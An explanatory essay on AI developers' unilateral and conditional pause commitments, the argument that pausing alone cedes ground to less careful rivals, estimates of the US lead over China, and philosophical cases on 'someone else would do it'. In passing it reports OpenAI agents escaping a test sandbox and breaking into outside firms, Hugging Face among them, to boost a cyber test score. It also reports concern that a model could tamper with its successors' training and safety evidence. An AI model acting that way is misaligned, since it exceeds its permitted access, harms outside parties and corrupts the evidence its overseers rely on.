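# Unilateral restraint and conditional pause commitments in AI development

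## What it means for an AI developer to hold back, alone or with others

Some companies that build advanced AI think parts of their own work may be dangerous enough to slow or stop. A pause is a temporary stop to a stated activity, such as training new models or releasing them. A company practises unilateral restraint when it holds back regardless of what its rivals do. It makes a conditional pause commitment when it promises to pause if named others do the same, or if they meet some other stated condition. In 2023 an open letter asked every laboratory to pause. By September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk) had all called for slower development within days of one another, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

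A frontier developer is a company training AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. In late 2026 these companies include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Anthropic, the maker of Claude; Google, through its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta; and SpaceXAI. Fortune (2026) reported that senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. It is less clear which other companies to include, but anyone who makes a promise about rivals has to decide who the rivals are. Chinese laboratories publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes these as closing the gap. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, reports that a dozen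 companies have published frameworks for managing the gravest risks from their models.

### Where a developer can stop

A developer can stop at the training, internal use or release stage, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* groups the company's safeguards in much the same way.

Developers train a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it does. In a later phase, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Frontier models now write and run code and use other software during this phase, so they can do damage before anyone decides to deploy them.

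Internal use begins when a company's staff start working with a model that outsiders cannot yet use. Much of that work is programming, including code for developing the next model. According to Axios, Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code.

Release gives outsiders access to the model, often in steps, with selected partners first and the general public later. A company can still withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights it has published.

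The most serious reason to stop at any of these points is the risk of losing control, meaning that an AI system might pursue aims its developers did not intend and they might be unable to correct it. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a set of voluntary rules for catastrophic risks, Anthropic expects this danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a heavily used model could tamper with the training of its successors and with the evidence about their safety. Withholding such a model from the public does not address that danger. A smaller failure of control has already happened. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Axios reported that the agents did this to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

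Misuse is the worry that people will use a working, obedient model to do harm. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a system that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and deploy a chemical or biological weapon with catastrophic potential. In cybersecurity, OpenAI judged that its model Astra can already find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access (*Path to Astra*). Misuse is mostly a reason to hold back release, but it can also be a reason to hold back development, because a thief who copies the weights has the model whether or not the company released it.

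If AI models do the research that produces better models, capabilities could outrun the effort to make them safe. Anthropic will consider its threshold for this risk crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Suppose that in an ordinary year more computing power and better algorithms each bring a threefold gain, or ninefold together. A year at double the pace would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold gain. Anthropic called in June 2026 for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown because it thought AI might soon improve itself without human oversight, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI lists among its main goals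 building an automated AI researcher and finding ways for people to stay part of the process.

Most of the practical examples in 2026 came from OpenAI alone. It stopped internal use of a model built to work unattended for long periods, then restored limited staff access once it had new safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July. That summer it also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) on August 18. In September it paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models all at once, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). When developers hold back a release, they usually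 limit or slow it rather than stop it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have given models to selected partners first and slowed the release of some, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted.

A developer can also pace its work, which means it keeps training models but improves their capabilities more slowly. According to ABC News, Amodei has proposed a "speed limit" on models that can develop improved versions of themselves, arguing that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would sacrifice little strategic advantage and might make AI much safer. The industry uses the word "pacing" loosely, and OpenAI put it in the title of a post about a partial pause. Safety work can also slow a company that hasn't decided to slow down. In the same post, OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored model activity, and acknowledged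 that tighter security had delayed frontier research.

The sacrifice a company makes by pausing depends on whether it stops releasing models, training them or using them internally. If it withholds a finished model, it loses revenue, but its researchers can keep working, and its lead (the time a rival would need to reach its current capability) may not shrink at all. Stopping training directly shortens that lead. Stopping internal use used to be a small sacrifice by comparison, but it becomes more like stopping training as models take over more of the research.

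### What the decision depends on

Unilateral restraint can be highly conditional, as long as the conditions are not about rivals. OpenAI's summer pause in training was unilateral because it did not depend on what any other company did. It still had a trigger, meaning an event or finding that sets a stop or a commitment in motion. OpenAI attributed its decision to the Hugging Face break-in and to early evidence that Astra might have reached the most serious level of cyber capability on the company's own scale.

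Restraint can instead depend on what rivals do. In an appendix to its policy, Anthropic considers a case where it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have a highly capable model can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic promises that it will then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, delaying its own development and deployment as needed until it does. The promise doesn't depend on any other developer signing an agreement.

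An agreement to hold back needs other parties. On November 30, 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. They want laboratories to agree on those limits and to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. At a staff meeting in September, Altman had raised the idea of a voluntary safety pause coordinated with rival laboratories, according to Siddiqui (2026) in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Such a pause could mean a written deal, or just several companies stopping because each can see that the others have, so in practice there can be little difference between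 agreeing with rivals and watching them.

A law binds every company it covers, including those that made no voluntary commitment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses and mitigates severe risks under California's frontier AI law and the European Union's AI Act. The process covers OpenAI's released models and, for some risks of a model circumventing oversight, models used internally. Requirements to assess and mitigate risks are much milder than an order to stop, but they still apply to a company when a competitor ignores them.

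### Promises about the model and promises about rivals

Much of the public argument about pausing confuses two kinds of conditional promise. In a capability-conditional promise, a developer commits to stop if its own model has a particular capability, and to wait until a particular safeguard exists. A developer making a rival-conditional promise agrees to hold back if other companies do, and only this kind is a conditional pause commitment.

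Promises conditional on a model's capabilities are the older and more common form in company policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, lists among these policies' shared features a commitment to halt development if a worrying capability emerges before the safeguards for it are ready. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy the model.

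OpenAI's handling of Astra is an example of such a promise. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that the model might be Critical in cybersecurity and extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. Eleven days later, a significant number of training and evaluation jobs were still waiting to be moved to more secure systems. On September 1, the company confirmed the Critical rating, its first, and set out the stronger safeguards required. It then released the model. Each step depended on what Astra could do and whether the protections were good enough.

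A promise can also depend on both a model's capabilities and what rivals are doing. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors applies only to "highly capable" models, those past its automated-research threshold.

| Situation | "We stop until safeguard Y exists" | "We stop if rivals do" | "We stop until Y exists, if rivals hold back too" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model can do X, no safeguard, rivals hold back | Must stop | Must stop | Must stop |
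| Model can do X, no safeguard, rivals carry on | Must stop | Free to continue | Free to continue |
| Model cannot do X, rivals hold back | Free to continue | Must stop | Free to continue |

People disagree most about the middle row, where a developer has a dangerous model, lacks the means to make it safe, and can see its competitors pressing on. If the developer made a capability-conditional promise, it has to stop anyway, and critics can say it has merely given its place to someone less careful. A rival-conditional promise avoids that criticism but doesn't restrain the developer when everyone is racing.

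Anthropic's original policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level, as GovAI describes. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of others from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry. Of those recommendations, it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It adds that it would strongly consider pausing in cases its listed commitments do not cover, which leaves unilateral restraint open as a choice but does not promise it. Saying only that Anthropic has a policy of pausing if things get dangerous therefore misses the change.

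The promises also fail in different ways. With a capability-conditional promise, the developer holds the evidence. This is convenient, but it means that the company that wants to continue also decides whether its model has crossed the threshold. The threshold itself may be hard to define. In July 2026 Anthropic revised its automated-research threshold to settle a disputed case, in which AI tools greatly speed up the work but overall progress stays level because other sources of progress are declining. It decided that this would not count as crossing the threshold, and conceded that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". With a rival-conditional promise, the evidence is inside other companies. Anthropic expects that in many cases it will not have enough information to know whether the conditions hold and will have to use its judgement.

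OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting AI systems to behave as intended) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported. Staff at several frontier developers say that competition prevents any one laboratory from slowing alone, although each of those companies could, in theory, slow down whenever it liked.

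## The argument that pausing alone hands the lead to less careful rivals

Companies that decline to slow down alone usually rely on the ceding-ground argument, which holds that a careful developer that pauses alone raises total risk because less careful rivals take its place. The clearest statement of this argument is in the introduction to the February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic wrote that if one company stopped to put safety measures in place while others went on training and deploying AI without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". More careful companies could then no longer study safety properly or work for the public good. The company added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. In a TIME interview quoted by Semafor, an Anthropic executive said it didn't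 make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, applies the argument to countries. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that when the heads of the largest American laboratories endorsed slower development on September 12, 2026, Sacks and others replied that slowing down just lets adversaries without the same safety concerns catch up. They were chiefly referring to China. Amodei, of Anthropic, had already accepted much of this argument. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he said a common objection to American AI laws, that China "will just jump ahead" if the United States slows itself down, was "absolutely correct".

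Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. If a careful developer pauses, its rivals continue at much the same pace.
2. Those rivals are less careful.
3. Total risk depends on who reaches a dangerous capability first, and on how they get there.
4. The developer that pauses loses its safety research, its example to the industry and its voice in policy.
5. So a lone pause raises total risk.

This is a factual claim about risk. Whether it would excuse a company for building something dangerous is a separate, moral question.

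### An invented example

A hypothetical example shows what the conclusion depends on. Suppose that only two companies can build an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe, and that the risk depends only on which of them builds it first. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if the careful company is first and 15% if its rival is. While both race, the careful company has a 60% chance of being first, so the total risk is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 15% = 9%.

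Now the careful company pauses, and its probability of arriving first falls to 0.2. If nothing else changes, total risk is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 15% = 13%. The pause has added four percentage points, which is the fall in the careful company's probability of winning (0.4) multiplied by the gap between the two companies' risks (10 points). A pause therefore does less harm if it reduces the careful company's chance of winning by less, or if the rival is only slightly riskier.

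However, a company with a competitor close behind has a reason to skimp on testing, and a pause could relieve that pressure on both companies. If, for example, the careful company's risk falls to 2% and the rival's to 10%, total risk is 8.4%, lower than when both were racing.

| Invented case | Probability that the careful company is first | Careful company's risk | Rival's risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
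| Both race | 0.6 | 5% | 15% | 9% |
| Careful company pauses, rival unmoved | 0.2 | 5% | 15% | 13% |
| Careful company pauses, race eases | 0.2 | 2% | 10% | 8.4% |

The rival now arrives first four times out of five, so total risk depends mostly on the rival's risk. With the careful company's risk at 2%, total risk is 0.4% + 0.8 × the rival's risk, which equals the original 9% when the rival's risk is 10.75%. The pause reduces total risk if the rival's risk falls below that figure. If it falls only to 12%, total risk is 10%, and the careful company would have done better to keep going.

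Nobody knows the real values. The example also leaves out timing. A pause by the leader may delay the dangerous system, whoever builds it, and give governments and researchers more time to prepare.

### Whether rivals would carry on regardless

Katja Grace, a co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people tend to assume an arms race without checking whether the payoffs favour racing. If the system is likely to destroy everyone, including whoever builds it, there's not much point in building it first.

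A more practical objection is that rivals' speed depends partly on the leader's. A leader shows which methods work, so followers can skip the failures. Its success also persuades investors to fund competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, mostly defends staying at the frontier but concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If so, a leader that stops should slow the field somewhat.

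Anthropic's own complaints about China support this objection. In July 2026 the company said Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through unauthorised distillation (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, gives a follower some of the leader's abilities at a fraction of the cost. A company that owes much of its progress to copying American models can't easily keep up that pace once there is nothing new to copy.

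In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how far Chinese models would trail American ones if American companies slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with domestic chips, talent and data from what they get from the United States. The latter includes smuggled chips, espionage, staff who return home, training environments bought from American suppliers, help from American models with research, and distillation. They single out distillation because it may matter a great deal and looks relatively fixable.

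Copying only partly weakens the argument against pausing alone. A follower can keep learning from models that are already public until it catches up with them, so the leader could lose its whole lead before the pause slows the follower. The pause would only deprive the follower of help in moving beyond those models.

The argument is stronger when the rivals are other American companies. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why have American AI models pulled ahead again?"; Qi Ruifeng, 2026) discusses an Artificial Analysis ranking in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon score 62 each. With three companies this close together, a pause by one would barely slow the field, though a pause by all three would slow it more.

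China's first response to the September calls was discouraging. According to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering". Singer thought this probably reflected the geopolitics of the moment, and that Beijing might reconsider once Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Singer's view of what Beijing might do is a guess, as is the confident prediction that China would never slow down.

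Pausing might also delay a company less than it seems to. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. If a steadier pace avoids such setbacks, a careful company may fall behind by much less than the time it spends on safety, or not at all. Parrack offers this as a possibility, and a few months of setbacks at one company are not enough evidence to establish it.

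### Whether the rivals are less careful

Every frontier developer tends to think of itself as the careful one. In the invented example, each company could put its own risk at 5% and its rival's at 15%, and conclude that it has a duty to keep going. At least one of them would be wrong. If both are really at 15%, the total risk is 15% whoever wins. A company that pauses would not add to that risk by letting the other go first, and any easing of the race would be a net benefit.

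The safety failures of 2026 suggest that the differences in safety between companies may be smaller than the companies believe. In the worst known incident, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But in September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar, less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had been its own. A company that takes this advice would find it hard to be very confident that it is three times safer than its competitors.

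A defender can reply that people can examine how careful a company is. Companies publish tests of their models and accounts of their safeguards, and Amodei wants independent evaluators to work inside every frontier company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic also requires itself to set out what it knows about competitors' safeguards whenever it justifies going ahead partly by the risks they pose. That is better than just asserting that the others are worse. Still, the company making the comparison can't see its rivals' safeguards from the inside, as it can its own, and it has a large commercial interest in the answer.

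Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They hold that nobody knows how to control an AI far more capable than people, so no developer is careful enough for the difference to matter. If the risks in the example are 95% and 97% instead of 5% and 15%, total risk is 95.8% while both companies race and 96.6% if the better one pauses. Ceding the lead then adds less than one percentage point of risk, which even a slight benefit from the pause would outweigh. However, Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect a lone pause to save anyone, and they want development to stop everywhere.

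Amodei disagrees about the size of the risk. In the November essay he writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. So even he accepts the argument about rivals as a reason to continue only while the careful developer's own risk is low enough. Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about whether that risk is low enough.

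When the rival is China, "less careful" covers two different fears. One is that Chinese developers will make more mistakes, and Berkowitz reported that nobody in China was having second thoughts like those American executives had in September. The other is that the Chinese government would use powerful AI to dominate other countries. Better Chinese safety engineering would not reduce the second danger, and a less intense race might not either. Anyone who puts the rival's risk at 15% mainly because of its government's intentions will therefore doubt that a pause could lower it to 10%.

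Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but calls the claimed danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would have to be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. These are fair questions about a lead of a few months, but they have less force if AI starts to improve itself quickly, because a few months could then separate very different levels of capability.

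### Whether it matters who gets there first

Suppose that both companies in the example eventually build the dangerous system, and that their risks of causing a catastrophe are independent. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is then 1 − (0.95 × 0.85), or about 19%, regardless of which company builds the system first. If the careful company uses a pause to cut its own risk from 5% to 2%, the total falls to about 17%, even if its rival builds the system first as a result.

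Some real dangers, such as misuse, look more like this than like a race with a single finish. A second company whose model helps people make biological weapons adds to the danger even if a better-guarded model came out first, especially if the second company publishes its model's weights. Leicht said similarly that if even one major developer stays out of an agreement to slow down, the world still faces almost as much risk.

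Being first matters only if the careful developer can use its lead to protect people from what comes later. Amodei thinks it can, since he expects well-directed AI to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Cybersecurity is the most convincing case, because defenders who have the stronger model first can find and repair flaws before attackers discover them. It is less clear what a careful laboratory with a few months' head start would do about a rival losing control of its own system.

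Defence may also depend more on how much AI a country can run than on who had it first. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for building and running AI models as China. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the US could run about nine times as many AI workers, enough for several defenders against every attacker. Slowing research wouldn't take those chips away, and it would free some of them for defence.

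### What a developer loses by stopping

The fourth premise is about influence, and Amodei's November essay is the fullest defence of it. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company builds AI carefully, succeeds commercially and so leads the rest of the industry to adopt better habits. Competitors can adopt safety techniques once someone has published them. Good practices also attract good staff. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. After a few such conversations, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says he has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the press.

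Some outside evidence supports this. According to Berkowitz, Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis all endorsed the direction of Amodei's September essay within nine hours of its publication. Anthropic had committed to admitting embedded evaluators regardless of what its rivals did, and Amodei notes that a White House accord later advocated similar steps across the industry. People would probably have paid less attention to an essay by the head of a company that had dropped out of AI development years earlier.

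But the endorsements came after months of alarming incidents, and the other executives had their own reasons to worry. Being at the frontier also didn't get Anthropic everything it wanted from politicians. Leicht observed the same week that President Trump had shown no interest in pacing and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. The story about recruits depends on the word of Amodei, who has the most reason to believe it. He also says in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

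The argument that a company gains influence by staying at the frontier is in tension with the claim that rivals would ignore a pause. Amodei's theory is that other companies watch Anthropic closely and copy what it does. If so, they might also copy its restraint, at least a little. They may well adopt a safety practice that requires little sacrifice but refuse to pause because they would have to give up much more. In that case, staying at the frontier mostly gives a company influence over practices that require little sacrifice.

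A developer that pauses training temporarily also remains in the field, with its existing models, its staff and, for a time, its customers. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By that reasoning, a laboratory that paused in late 2026 would have plenty of safety research to do. Its ability to do useful research would decline later, as rivals' models grew more capable than the ones it was studying and its revenue began to suffer. Anthropic's fear of losing its ability to do safety research is therefore a much stronger objection to a long pause than to a short one.

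A pause might even make a company more credible. Sacks challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their appeals would look like "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape the rules in their own favour. At the same time, he was warning that slowing down would help America's adversaries. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, partly because it would show China that the United States is serious about a deal. China might believe this signal because sending it would require a sacrifice. Nobody has tried it, so it is unknown whether it would change China's position.

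### Slowing by as much as the lead

A developer that accepts the ceding-ground argument can still slow down to work on safety if it is ahead, as long as it stops slowing before a rival overtakes it. Amodei applied this to countries in September, when he wrote that pacing within democracies would be "limited by the lead that U.S. companies have over authoritarian regimes". He argued that slowing by more than that would let projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party pull ahead and create a significant risk to national security.

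If the leader is three months ahead and the follower's speed stays the same, the leader can stop completely for three months or work at half speed for six before the follower draws level. In both cases, the leader reaches each later capability three months later than it otherwise would have. Slowing down less sharply makes the slowdown last longer but doesn't increase the total delay, which can't exceed the lead without the follower overtaking.

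A short pause could be worthwhile even if the rival doesn't change at all. In the earlier example, suppose a short pause lets the careful company cut its own risk from 5% to 2%, while its probability of arriving first falls from 0.6 to 0.5. The rival's risk stays at 15%. Total risk then falls from 9% to 8.5%. The pause lowers total risk as long as the careful company's probability of arriving first stays above about 0.46. So even if all its factual premises are granted, the ceding-ground argument counts against long pauses but doesn't rule out short ones.

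How long the leader can pause without falling behind depends on the follower. If the follower moves at half its normal speed without new American models to learn from, a three-month lead allows a six-month pause. If spies steal the leader's weights, the lead disappears at once, and Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could gain most of it through theft or distillation. He thinks a slower pace would give laboratories time to improve their security, which is not currently on track to keep out a hostile state.

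Parrack also thinks that months of research are the wrong measure of the American lead. A leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. He estimates that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, with the speedup limited because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. If that is right, the American laboratory could let its rival catch up and then match the rival's speed with only part of its compute, leaving the rest for safety and security. Anthropic agrees that democracies have a substantial lead in compute, which it calls the most important ingredient of frontier models. The advantage would shrink if export controls on chips failed, or if China pooled its compute and competing American companies did not. Parrack addresses both objections, which are serious for a plan that involves first giving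 up the research lead.

### How large the lead is

Most public estimates compare the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's servers, with the best open-weight ones. This is a reasonable stand-in for the gap between the US and China, because the strongest open-weight model is Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the day when a public closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

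Other researchers estimate somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives an estimate of about 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete, and cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI. The gap in hacking ability is wider. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the top open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier. British and American government institutes tested an earlier Kimi model in July and reported the results in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The model scored less than half as well as the top American models, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

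| Follower, compared with the leading closed or US models | Measure | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, open-weight) | General ability, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Amazon Ergo (US, open-weight) | General ability, December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Open-weight models as a group | Length of tasks completed, September 2026 | About 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| GLM-5.3 (Chinese, open-weight) | Cyber ability | 6–7 months | Barry |
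| Kimi K3 (Chinese) | Cyber ability, July 2026 | 32.2% against an average of 76.2% | Shen |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Chinese, open-weight) | General ability, revised index, December 2026 | 47 points against 65 | Qi |

It is unclear whether the gap is growing. Qi thinks it is. No Chinese model is in the top ten of the ranking he discusses, and he suspects that American companies are pulling away because their models now help build the next ones. But Artificial Analysis made its tests harder in late October, and the same Kimi model ranked fourth under the old version. Qi considers the new tests fairer because they include more real software engineering and scientific research. Raschka's figures, which use a common scale over time, show no obvious trend. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when its weights came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. The lag also depends on when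 models are released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights became public and 93 days behind a month later, simply because time had passed.

All these figures describe public models. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and a Chinese company could also have an unreleased model. A developer deciding how long it can pause without losing its lead would want to compare its private models with its rivals', but it can't see theirs.

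For planning purposes, three to seven months is a fair estimate of the lead, given the evidence. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. If the follower keeps up its pace, the existing lead would provide at most about seven months of that time.

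### Whether anyone spends a lead

American developers as a group may be three months or more ahead of China, but each of them is much closer to its American competitors. A company that paused alone would fall behind a domestic rival long before China caught up. Amodei's plan therefore has companies in democratic countries coordinate their pace, though he acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult without the government's help.

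Companies sometimes give up some of their lead. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times sacrificed revenue or "substantial chunks" of its commercial lead for its mission. In November 2026, Anthropic agreed to try waiting 14 days after developing a more capable model before using it for AI research. Lifland's median projection is that if Anthropic did this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. He found that a six-week delay to pretraining, the first large phase of training, would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued, though he suspects his model slightly underestimates the effect. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. The projected delays from that are about two months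 for the full automation of AI research and three and a half to five months for the automation of nearly all white-collar work.

A delay of two to four weeks is small compared with a lead of three to seven months, and Anthropic could probably delay longer without falling behind China. OpenAI and Google are the greater difficulty, because their best models are only three points behind Anthropic's. In its policy, Anthropic promises to delay if it is the only company with a highly capable model, but the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".

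Lifland would instead use the lead to pause first, while the United States still has some margin, and negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if negotiations failed and China seemed set on racing regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing the race. Amodei calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and would keep building throughout, at a slower pace. Both accept that the lead limits how far the United States can slow without China, but they disagree about whether careful development within that limit could make AI safe enough. If it couldn't, preserving the lead would matter much less than persuading China to slow down too.

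## Whether "someone else would build it anyway" justifies building it

Even if every factual premise of the ceding-ground argument is true, and a developer that stopped alone would leave the world no safer, it doesn't follow that the developer may carry on. That conclusion also needs a moral principle, roughly that an act is acceptable if refraining from it would not make things better. Consequentialists, who judge acts only by their outcomes, accept something like this principle. Most other people accept it in some cases and find it appalling in others.

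"My stopping wouldn't help" can mean that the outcome would be the same whether or not I take part, or that it would be worse if I stay out, because whoever replaces me would do more damage. The ceding-ground argument depends on the second, stronger claim.

### Glover's weapons scientist

*It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (Glover, 1975) discusses the weaker claim. The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that someone else will do it if he doesn't. Glover points out that someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or a police torturer too, and hardly anyone would accept the same excuse from them.

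As a consequentialist, Glover finds the excuse hard to dismiss. He first separates it from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit says he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that we should count tiny harms as fractions, not as zero. Each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of a hundred lost lunches, which is one lunch. However, this reasoning doesn't count against the scientist if a replacement would do exactly the same work, because then he adds no harm at all.

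Asking "what if everyone did that?" doesn't show that a scientist is wrong to take a job someone else would take anyway, either. Glover follows the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that a proper description of an act has to include its circumstances. On that description, if every scientist took such a job whenever an equally good replacement was waiting, the research would go on much as it does now. Applying the test without considering what others will do can lead to disaster. A state that relies on deterrence might conclude that it should disarm, and then be destroyed because no other state did.

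Glover also rejects an appeal to fairness. He argues that when one person stops helping to push a car, the others have to push harder, but a person who doesn't vote puts no extra burden on other voters. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's teaching notes on Glover's paper, objects that people who care about fairness think it wrong not to do your share even when this burdens nobody.

Glover thinks the excuse usually fails once the other consequences are considered. The scientist could do useful research instead, while the rival candidate probably wouldn't choose work for its social value. By refusing on principle, he makes weapons research a little less respectable among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he took the job and worked slowly on purpose, he would have to deceive people constantly, and the dishonesty might spread to the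 rest of his life. Glover also stresses "spirals", in which the number of people doing something affects how many do it next, as when people abandon a currency because others are abandoning it. He concludes that the no-difference argument "often is defeated by consideration of alternatives and side effects, especially spirals".

The argument that someone else would build it anyway sometimes holds. For an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects, the side effects might favour taking the job. Glover says we should accept the argument in that case, though sometimes without saying so publicly. He adds that a refusal by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter enormously.

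### Williams's George

In *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams describes a case in which refusing would make things worse. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. He is in poor health and can't find work, and his wife's job supports the family, at some cost to their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare, which George opposes. If George refuses, the job will go to a man with no such scruples, who would probably pursue the research with greater zeal. The older chemist admits that he wants George partly because this man's zeal alarms him.

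This is the ceding-ground argument applied to one job. A utilitarian, a consequentialist who measures outcomes by people's happiness, would tell George to accept because his family would be better off and the weapons would take longer to develop.

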